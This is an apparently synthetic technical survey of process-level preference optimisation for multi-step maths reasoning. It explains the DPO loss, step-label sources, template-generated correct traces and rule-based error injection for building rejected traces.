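# Process-level preference optimisation for multi-step reasoning, with rejected traces made by error injection

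## Reasoning traces, preference pairs and the two kinds of supervision

Process-level preference optimisation trains a large language model to reason more reliably over several steps. The training data consists of pairs of worked solutions to the same problem, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training moves the model towards the chosen solution and away from the rejected one. The method is process-level when the labels depend on the quality of the steps and not only on the final answer. Checking the steps by hand is slow and expensive. A cheaper method, called error injection, is to take a correct solution, deliberately add a mistake, such as changing a minus to a plus or dropping a term, and use the result as the rejected solution. Most of the work concerns mathematics, where final answers are easy to check.

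### How a model assigns a probability to a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and then picks one. The written steps between a question and its final answer make up the reasoning trace. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that a model produces these steps by the same next-token prediction as any other text. The steps can therefore contain mistakes, and they may be a plausible story that does not reflect the computation behind the answer.

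The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. Products like this shrink fast: a trace of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. It is easier to add logarithms:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

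Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the trace with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$. The 200-token trace has a log-probability of about −21.

A step is a stretch of the trace whose boundaries depend largely on formatting. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each line as a step and expect the answer on the last line. Other groups split at blank lines. A model can put two calculations on one line, and a single label then has to cover both. Since a trace's log-probability is a sum, grouping its terms by step gives the log-probability of each step given the question and the steps before it.

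Supervised fine-tuning, which usually precedes preference training, raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for traces that the model should imitate. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between these alternatives, so it penalises a harmless rewording as well as a wrong operator. A preference pair also specifies a trace to reject.

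### The DPO loss

In the older way of learning from preferences, developers first fitted a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to people's choices between responses. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

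Their argument runs as follows. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form: it is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the whole divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

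Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over every possible response. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, makes this harmless. Under it, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, which cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for one pair:

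$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\right]\right), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of response $y$ under the model in training and its probability under the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The difference in square brackets is the margin. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

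At the start the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the margin is 0. The loss is then $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training raises the chosen log-ratio by 4 and lowers the rejected one by 6, the margin becomes 10, which means that the odds of the chosen trace against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold relative to the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logistic function is evaluated at 1, where its value is 0.731, and the loss is about 0.313. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same margin would give a loss of only 0.007, leaving little pressure to widen the margin further. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

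Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logistic factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 at a margin of 10. It approaches 1 when the model ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

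The loss depends only on the margin, so a chosen trace that falls by 5 beside a rejected one that falls by 15 gives the same 0.313. The loss can therefore improve during training while the good trace becomes less likely (likelihood displacement). The loss also does not depend on where the pair came from. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses and people pick the better one, whereas a template solution and its spoiled copy may resemble nothing the model would write. When the source of the responses is unavailable as a reference model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference on the chosen responses to narrow the gap. Their experiments covered sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about multi-step mathematics.

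### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision labels a trace only by whether its final answer is right. Process supervision labels the steps, or the trace by the quality of its steps. The two can disagree, as they would on a solution printed by Uesato and colleagues that reaches the correct answer, 12, but includes the nonsensical statement that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The solution passes a check of its answer but fails a check of its steps.

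Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, formalises the distinction. Under outcome supervision, the learner receives each full trace with one bit marking success or failure. Under process supervision, it also receives one bit per step. Emadi's model assumes that each step obscures part of the difference between good and bad earlier steps, so the number of samples needed to judge an early step from final results alone grows exponentially with the number of steps between it and the result. Step scores can also mislead, because a 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step averages 99 correct steps but gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time.

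Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One model learned by reinforcement from its own traces that reached the right answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning on complete human-written solutions, which the group counts as process supervision. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the process-trained one, but their traces differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. These trace figures are uncertain, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% for the outcome-trained model and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the process-trained model, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object.

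In the same experiments, the two kinds of supervision partly overlapped. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to the dataset. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a similar effect, rewarding a model for judging outcomes correctly to make it better at checking steps.

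Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reached a firmer conclusion in favour of process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They kept the solution-writing model fixed and compared reward models by how often the solution each ranked highest was correct. On 500 problems from MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, their process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps, picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and beat its outcome-trained counterpart. The two had trained on different data, so this comparison alone cannot show which kind of supervision is better. A smaller, cleaner test used the same solutions and varied only the labels. Process labels gave better results at every dataset size, but a large PRM had supplied them because human labels on that scale would have cost too much.

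Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the earlier work to scale. On their curves, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues had trained their PRM on fewer than 10,000 step labels, while Lightman and colleagues had 800,000. Their explanation seems reasonable, though the base model and the difficulty of the problems also changed.

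### Four sources of step labels

Process supervision requires step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the ways of obtaining them as a trade-off between fidelity and scale, with human annotation favouring fidelity.

Human labels are expensive and noisy. For PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous.

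The most common automatic method for labelling steps has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed two versions. A hard label marks the step as good if any continuation succeeds, and a soft label records the fraction that do. The method needs no human readers but takes a lot of computation. For 32 solutions of 10 steps each, with 8 continuations per step, a single problem requires 2,560 further generations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) cuts the time and computation by more than 80% by measuring how far each step shifts the model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from a wrong one.

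A more basic problem is that counting successes measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. A capable model can repair a wrong step and still finish correctly, and a weak one can make a mistake after a correct step. Wang and colleagues reported 86% accuracy for hard labels on 160 hand-checked GSM8K steps, with four continuations per step. More continuations made the labels less accurate, apparently because wrong steps then had more chances to lead to a correct answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% agreement across seven models. PRM800K's problems are harder, which probably explains part of the drop. When the researchers discounted continuations that openly corrected the step, agreement rose to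 between 67% and 71%.

A third option is to have a stronger model judge whether each step is right, which takes one reading of the solution instead of dozens of continuations. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score balances catching flawed solutions against accepting sound ones. PRMs trained on human labels scored 56.5, those trained on a model's judgements 46.5, and those trained on labels from sampled continuations 40.1. The last two used the same 860,000 solutions, so their scores are fairly comparable, but the human labels covered a different, smaller set of about 264,000. The order reversed when the PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer,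 although the gaps there were about a point.

A judging model fails more often on flawed solutions than on sound ones. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. OpenAI's o1-mini located it in 74.8%. Both models date from 2024, so the direction of the bias is a better guide than its size. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which the judge and the sampled continuations agreed about the location of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

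Error injection seems to avoid the trade-off altogether, because the error is inserted deliberately and the wrong step needs no separate labelling. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), each wrong step replaces a correct one that is still available, so comparing the two is enough to confirm that the new step is wrong. A program can make the edit with almost no compute, while a language model needs one or two calls.

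The label can still be wrong, because an edit does not always introduce the intended error. For example, changing the plus in 2 + 2 to a times still gives 4. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to include specified kinds of error. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the results approved a little over 92% of the changes. Labels for the type of error are less reliable than labels for whether there is an error at all. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, asked GPT-5 for wrong solutions of a given type in 100 cases, then read them and found that 18 did not match the type. When GPT-5 did the checking, it classified only 8% as mismatches.

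That last figure should reduce confidence in pipelines where one model injects errors and another approves the results. In *FormalRx* (2026), which deals with translating mathematics into formal language, for example, a second model checked about 56,000 altered statements and passed 52,521. In a multi-step trace, the guarantee covers only the altered step. Uesato and colleagues mark everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues leave it unlabelled, so each dataset has to choose a convention for the later steps.

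### Three units of preference

Once a step is labelled, there is still a choice about what to put in the preference pair. Suppose a problem asks how many bags a shop fills if it has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 6 pencils and packs the rest into bags of 6. If the second step adds the 6 instead of subtracting it, and the third step follows from the wrong number, there are three ways to present the error in the pair.

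| Unit | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | The question | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30; 30 ÷ 6 = 5 | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 + 6 = 42; 42 ÷ 6 = 7 |
| Continuation from a step | The question and 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 6 = 30; 30 ÷ 6 = 5 | 36 + 6 = 42; 42 ÷ 6 = 7 |
| Single step | The question and 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 36 + 6 = 42 |

The DPO formula is the same in every row, and only the contents of $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ change. The usual objection to comparing whole traces is that rejecting one also penalises its correct steps, so some methods, including Step-DPO, compare single steps. This objection is strongest when the two traces are separate attempts at the problem. Here both traces open with identical steps, so the terms for those steps are equal and cancel in the margin.

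In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that single-step pairs ignore every step except the first wrong one. Because the loss is unchanged, they regard the approach as closer to a method of building data than to a new kind of training. Their own method keeps whole traces and weights each step's contribution to the gradient according to its score from a PRM.

The source of the labels limits the choice of unit. A human annotator who marks the first error in a model's solution supplies the shared opening and the rejected step, but someone still has to write or sample a correct step to pair with it. A trace with an injected error comes with its original version, so it can yield any of the three kinds of pair.

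## Generating correct traces and checking them

Error injection only works if the original trace is correct. If the original contains a mistake before the injected error, both traces share it and its terms cancel in the DPO margin. If the mistake comes afterwards, training pushes the model towards it. The edit may also repair the original by accident, which reverses the pair's labels. Researchers take correct traces from people, template programs, symbolic solvers and language models, which offer different guarantees.

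### Four sources of correct traces

Human-written solutions are an obvious first source of correct traces. Those in GSM8K are in plain language, mostly with one calculation per line, so they split easily into steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reports that OpenAI had workers re-solve every problem, with none assigned a problem they had written. The researchers repaired or discarded any problem on which the final answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller subset, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement. Both rounds compared final answers, so they give little assurance that the individual steps are correct.

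Later audits found more errors. *KisMATH* (2025) reports that a comparison of 1,000 GSM8K test problems with responses from OpenAI's o3 model found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the share of GSM8K with errors at 5%, although their count for a sample of 300 questions (26 badly written, one mislabelled) comes to 9%. One bad question has ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes answer keys that treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear, a mistake that can appear in a solution with perfect arithmetic.

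A template program generates a question and its solution together, from the same numbers. This guarantees correct arithmetic, but a wrong formula in the template affects every problem it generates. Zhang (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, had GPT-4 write 7,473 templates and generated an average of 1,000 problems from each. The pipeline counts a problem as verified if its solution code runs without errors and returns a result. This test catches crashes but not wrong formulas, because there is no independent result to compare with. In one printed example, the code also rounds the result to a whole number, which could hide a case where somebody sells half an item.

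Symbolic solvers and provers apply fixed rules, so they can guarantee that every step is correct. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) use a program that builds proofs of up to eight steps in logical notation from about 50 deduction rules, then translates each formula into English. The guarantee applies to the formulas, so the English steps are correct only if the translation preserves their meaning. Chi and Wang's pipeline for preference pairs also relies on a symbolic prover.

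The last source of correct traces is a language model whose solutions are filtered by their final answers. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem and sorted them this way. This is outcome supervision, so flawed steps can get through. In a small hand check, 4 of 10 correct-answer traces from a Gemma model and 2 of 10 from a Qwen model were fundamentally flawed. Model samples have the advantage of resembling the writing of the model being trained.

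### A template program, step by step

*LPDS* (2026) defines a symbolic template as one that encodes the variables, their constraints and the whole reasoning procedure, as well as varying the words as an ordinary text template does. Problems from the same symbolic template differ in names and numbers but share a reasoning graph, meaning that they have the same steps and the same dependencies between them.

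For a template about buying pens, the program first draws parameters from lists of allowed values, say 6 boxes, 12 pens per box, 2 dollars per pen and a 25% discount. The lists have to exclude awkward combinations, such as a discount that leaves a fraction of a cent. A seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the draw repeatable.

Next, the program fills in the question: "A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Each pen costs 2 dollars. Maya buys 6 boxes and gets 25% off. How much does she pay?" It then evaluates the template's formulas in order and writes each result into a sentence.

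| Formula | Value | Written step |
|---|---|---|
| boxes × pens per box | 72 | Maya buys 6 × 12 = 72 pens. |
| pens × price | 144 | At full price they cost 72 × 2 = 144 dollars. |
| full price × discount rate | 36 | The discount is 25% of 144, which is 36 dollars. |
| full price − discount | 108 | Maya pays 144 − 36 = 108 dollars. |

The program should compute with whole numbers or fractions so that every intermediate value is exact. Floating-point arithmetic turns 0.1 + 0.2 into 0.30000000000000004, and a trace containing that number would not be a clean example. The program also keeps the formulas alongside the values, so it can later change one value and recompute only the steps that depend on it.

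This method makes it easy to generate many problems. Ten allowed values for each of the four parameters would give 10,000 different problems, all with the same four steps.

### A generator with labelled errors

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) describe a generator of this kind in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. It has twelve template functions, covering topics such as percentages, rates, geometry and compound interest. Each problem has two to four hops, where a hop is a reasoning step with its own turn in a conversation. Without any input from a person or language model, the functions draw their numbers from fixed lists using random seed 42 and compute every intermediate result exactly.

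The 500 base problems yield 1,400 traces, of which 500 are correct. In each of the other 900, the program replaces the answer to one hop with a wrong one, rewrites all later hops from the wrong value, and flags each of them as `propagates_prior_error`. The flag lets users separate the step where the error entered from the steps that only inherit it.

The wrong answers are of five types:

- an off-by-one error adds 1 to the correct value;
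- a wrong operator changes the calculation, for example from multiplication to addition;
- a wrong unit gives, say, hours where the answer is in minutes;
- a magnitude error multiplies the correct value by ten;
- a wrong percentage base uses 100 − *p* in place of *p*, confusing what someone keeps with what they lose.

These traces could supply preference pairs, but Goel and colleagues used them to study models with frozen weights. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to each model's internal activations and measured its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On all five model variants, the probe scored above 0.98 at detecting an injected error in the earlier steps. It scored between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance, at predicting whether that error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one.

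The detection scores may partly reflect surface cues, because the correct and corrupted contexts differ in their digits or units. Still, every score stayed above 0.91 when the probe had to detect an error type missing from its training data. The failure to predict wrong answers is based on less data, because an error can only spoil a problem that the model would otherwise have solved, and the four standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Neither result shows whether training on such traces would improve a model's reasoning, though the detection scores suggest that injected arithmetic errors are easy to separate from correct steps.

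### What automatic checks catch and miss

Arithmetic is the easiest part of a trace to check. Cobbe and colleagues added machine-readable annotations of the calculations to GSM8K's solutions so that a model could use a calculator, and a program can recompute these annotations to find errors. This doesn't cover every calculation, because their annotation software often skipped lines it could have annotated.

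It is harder to check that a step is derivable, meaning that it follows from the question and the steps before it. For a proof in logical notation, a program can test this completely. For a word problem, a simple program can only confirm that every number in a step comes from the question or the result of an earlier step. In the pen problem, 6 × 2 = 12 passes this test because 6 and 2 are both in the question, but multiplying boxes by the price of one pen makes no sense. Checking the final answer would usually expose the mistake, unless a second mistake cancelled it.

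A relevant step can also lack a justification. Suppose the shop gives its discount only on orders above 100 dollars. A trace that goes straight from a full price of 144 to a discount of 36 has correct arithmetic, uses only available numbers and ends at 108, but it never establishes that the order qualifies. If the program later draws numbers that bring the full price to 100 dollars or less, the same template will wrongly apply the discount.

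Morishita and colleagues found the logical version of this problem in preliminary experiments. Models given the fact F and the rule "F and G imply H" often concluded H, although nothing had established G. The researchers therefore added up to 20 distractors to each problem, including facts and rules that fall just short of supporting a conclusion. Training on the full corpus raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B across 31 benchmarks from 47.9 to 52.0. Training on the corpus without distractors raised it to only 50.6, the lowest score among the five reduced versions they tried.

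Some traces are also correct under only one reading of the question. If the pen template contained "6 boxes of 12 pens at 2 dollars each", a reader could take 2 dollars as the price of a box. The full price would then be 12 dollars and the final price 9. The solution code returns 108 either way, because its calculation doesn't depend on the wording. Zhang's worked example has the same weakness. Emily has 15 apples and buys "3 times more apples", for which the solution uses 45, though some readers would say 60.

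Giving the finished question to several independent solvers is a better test of wording. Vendrow and colleagues did this with leading language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They point out that the method gives only a lower bound on the number of flawed questions, because all the models may interpret an ambiguous question the same way. It should work well for templates, because a few problems from each template are enough to expose a flaw shared by all its problems.

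### The problem of uniform text

Correct traces can still make poor training data if they are all worded alike. In a preference pair built from templates, the chosen and rejected traces use the same stock sentences, so the model cannot tell them apart by style. But it may learn to tell them apart only within those sentences, and the training may then have little effect on solutions it writes in its own words.

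A 2026 student project from a Stanford course compared different sources of preference pairs. Because it is coursework with about 50 test problems, it is worth reading mainly for its design. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines three or four numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. The students trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. They varied the pairs and kept the training objective the same. A program confirmed that every chosen trace from the three synthetic sources was correct.

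| Source of pairs | Rejected trace | Average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data supplied by the course | As supplied | 0.60 |
| Teacher model (Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters) | A wrong attempt by the teacher | 0.62 |
| The same teacher model | A wrong attempt in a valid format | 0.61 |
| Symbolic solver | The correct equation with one operator changed | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its own trace with the final equation changed | 0.24 |

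Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, here averaged over *k* = 1, 4, 8 and 16. The students blame the solver's poor result on its uniform text and on rejected traces that were too easy to recognise. Their design can't separate these possible causes, because the solver pairs differed from the teacher pairs in both the chosen and the rejected traces.

The GPT-4o-mini result also suggests that uniformity isn't the whole explanation, because that model's traces were natural and varied but did far worse than the solver's. Perhaps the teacher's traces did best because the teacher came from the same family as the model being trained and wrote in a similar way. With 50 problems, each score could be off by about seven points from sampling alone, so the 16-point gap between solver and teacher is probably real. But the teacher solved only 674 of the 4,000 problems it attempted,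 most of them the easier kind with three numbers, while the solver solved all 40,000 of its own.

Larger experiments on wording have found smaller effects. Morishita and colleagues normally give each logical formula dozens of possible English expressions. When they used only one per formula, the average score fell only from 52.0 to 51.3, and the score on logic benchmarks stayed at 52.2. In an earlier study, *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), models trained on plainly worded proofs did about as well as models trained on more varied versions, with average scores of 70.4 and 70.7 in one comparison. The paper's explanation is that general training already exposes a model to many ways of saying "if A, then B".

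Variety may matter more when the test uses unfamiliar wording. *In-Context VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, varied the number of training templates from 1 to 48. Success on the original instructions was close to its ceiling with very few templates, but success on reworded instructions kept improving up to about 24 templates.

Paraphrasing is the simplest remedy. Chandra and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reword human solutions without changing their content, then fine-tuned smaller Gemma models on the results. On 500 MATH problems, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 20% when trained on the reworded solutions and 17% when trained on the originals, and a 9-billion-parameter model scored 37% and 30%. These are the best test scores reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for both conditions. Chandra and colleagues attribute the gain to the reworded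 text being closer to what the model would write, so the experiment is better evidence for matching the model's style than for adding variety.

A program can also reorder the steps, provided each step still comes after the ones it depends on. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three logic datasets with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Adding reordered solutions to the training data raised each model's average accuracy on problems in their original form by between 1.7 and 3.0 points, though part of that gain could come from the extra data. Shuffling the steps without regard to their dependencies did worse than valid reordering in 15 of 18 comparisons. Shuffling the premises in the question as well as the steps in the solution also did worse in 15 of 18, so more variation is not always better.

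The steps of some problems can go in only one order. The pen problem's four steps have 24 possible orders, but only one respects the dependencies between them. A template can still vary the trace by including a second route to the answer, such as taking 25% off the price of each pen first and then multiplying 1.50 dollars by 72.

Both the paraphrasing and the reordering experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so their gains may not carry over to DPO. To build preference pairs, a pipeline also has to reword the correct trace before injecting the error. If it paraphrases only the chosen trace, the two traces will differ in style as well as correctness, and training can widen the margin on style alone. The rewording model can make mistakes, so the checks have to run again on the reworded trace.

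## Injecting typed errors to make rejected traces

An injector is the program or language model that turns a copy of a correct trace into the rejected one. It must choose which step to change, what type of error to insert, whether later steps should follow from the error, and how to confirm that the new trace is wrong. Most of the pipelines below supplied flawed traces for training or testing PRMs, or for studying imitation. They show how to build a rejected trace, but not how DPO training on it would affect a model.

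### Choosing the step and the error

The position of the error limits how much of the trace can change. An error in the first step of the pen trace can alter all four results, while an error in the last step can alter only one.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes injecting one to four errors into a fifth of the training traces, at positions chosen uniformly at random. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, always corrupt either the first or the last equation, which makes early errors easy to compare with late ones. A fixed position seems risky for preference pairs, because a model could learn to avoid whatever usually appears there without learning to recognise the mistake.

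Some errors fit only certain steps. In *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert 20 types of error into correct traces of about nine steps. Mistakes in restating the problem first appeared at step 1.5 on average, and mistakes in combining earlier conclusions at step 7.2. In the pen trace, a wrong percentage base can only go in the discount step. An injector that picks the step and the error type independently will therefore choose some errors that don't fit their steps.

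Designers can choose the error types by judgement, as with the five in Goel and colleagues' generator, or derive them from observed mistakes. For *FormalRx*, researchers read about 2,000 faulty translations of mathematics before settling on 28 categories. An error type need not involve a false statement. Song and colleagues include redundant steps and circular reasoning, although they note that a redundant step doesn't affect correctness. Rejecting a trace because of a redundant step would teach a model to be concise as much as to be correct.

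### Carrying the error forward

Here are several ways to spoil the pen trace. Every version begins with the correct step 6 × 12 = 72.

| Version | Full price | Discount | Maya pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 × 2 = 144 | 25% of 144 = 36 | 144 − 36 = 108 |
| Wrong operator, propagated | 72 + 2 = 74 | 25% of 74 = 18.50 | 74 − 18.50 = 55.50 |
| Wrong operator, not propagated | 72 + 2 = 74 | 25% of 144 = 36 | 144 − 36 = 108 |
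| Wrong percentage base, propagated | 72 × 2 = 144 | 75% of 144 = 108 | 144 − 108 = 36 |
| Wrong operator, silent return | 72 + 2 = 74 | 25% of 74 = 18.50 | 144 − 36 = 108 |

With propagation, the only unjustified step is the one that adds 2 to 72. The discount and the final price follow correctly from the wrong full price, and the answer of 55.50 fails an answer check. Without propagation, the discount step uses 144, a number that no earlier step produced, but the trace still ends at 108, so outcome supervision would label it correct.

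The silent return also passes an answer check. The wrong price persists for one step, then the right values reappear with no mention of the mistake. In the extreme case, the version without propagation, they reappear immediately.

Using the wrong percentage base swaps the last two results, so the correct and corrupted traces contain the same values. A program that checked only whether the expected numbers appeared, in any order, would accept both.

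Propagation makes the trace coherent, but it also makes the error harder to locate. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. They check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step follows from it. They prove that a checker that tests only the first condition will miss some breaks between steps. In the pen trace without propagation, the break is easy to see because one step gives a full price of 74 and the next takes 25% of 144. The propagated version has no such break, and the only evidence of the error is in the step that contains it.

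An earlier experiment suggests that a model is less likely to recover from a wrong number when that number is repeated. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in a correct solution and had the model continue from there. They checked by hand that each error would change the answer if the model carried it through. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. GPT-4 and the two other models tested also recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size.

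Some of those recoveries were silent returns, which Yee and colleagues call unfaithful recoveries. Silent returns seem to be rare in unedited traces. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for them in models' own solutions and found no evidence of them beyond cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Training against a rejected trace whose error does not propagate may therefore penalise a pattern that the model would seldom produce.

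Injecting an error has the advantage of isolating one change. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, point out that wrong solutions written by a model may contain several interacting errors. They ask a strong language model to rewrite exactly one step of a solution that reaches the correct answer, leaving the rest unchanged, then train a smaller model to find the altered step and choose the better version. *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, instead regenerates every step after the error so that the solution stays coherent. Professional annotators audited all 1,044 examples to confirm that the location of the first error was unambiguous.

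### Confirming that the trace is wrong

The test that needs the least computation compares the new value with the old one. An injector can also prevent some failures by excluding edits that cannot change the result. For example, the rules of Misra and colleagues exclude multiplying or dividing by 1, and they allow swapping two numbers only in subtraction or division, since 2 × 72 equals 72 × 2.

For a propagated error, the program can also compare the final answer with the original one. If the original is correct, a different answer shows that the edited trace contains an error. An unchanged answer could mean that the edit was harmless, that a later calculation cancelled it, or that the trace went back to the right value without marking the correction. A pipeline that discards every trace with an unchanged answer will also lose the examples where process labels add the most information beyond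 outcome labels.

A structural check is weaker still. The automatic filter in *StructReward* confirms that exactly one step has changed materially and that a program can still parse the response, but not that the new step is wrong. Suppose the language model rewrites the pen discount as "50 cents off each of 72 pens makes 36 dollars". The step has changed but is correct, so a preference pair containing it would label a sound solution as rejected.

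A derivability check would catch this, but word problems rarely allow a complete one, so rule-based injectors usually rely on recomputation.

### Six rules based on a model's mistakes

Misra and colleagues wanted errors that resembled a model's own, so they briefly trained OLMo-2-1B and collected 601 of its incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. After reading 30 of them, they settled on six types of error. Two of the researchers then classified all 601 solutions and found that 93.51% contained at least one of the six types.

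They wrote a rule for each type, using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding and replacing text. Applied to the second step of the pen trace, 72 × 2 = 144, the rules would work like this:

| Error | Rule | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated operand | Replace a number with a random one from 1 to 1,000 | 72 × 417 = 30,024 |
| Operator swap | Exchange plus with minus, or times with divide | 72 ÷ 2 = 36 |
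| Operand error | Use another number from the question, or reverse a subtraction or division | 72 × 6 = 432 |
| Added step | Append an operation with a number from the question | 72 × 2 × 6 = 864 |
| Forgotten step | Delete an operation and its number | 72 = 72 |
| Calculation error | Keep the calculation and multiply its result by a random factor | 72 × 2 = 151.2 |

The program then replaces the old result wherever it appears later, recalculates the equations that depend on it and rewrites the final answer. It could corrupt 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions. The others skip or imply steps, so a result does not appear in the next equation and the program has nothing to replace.

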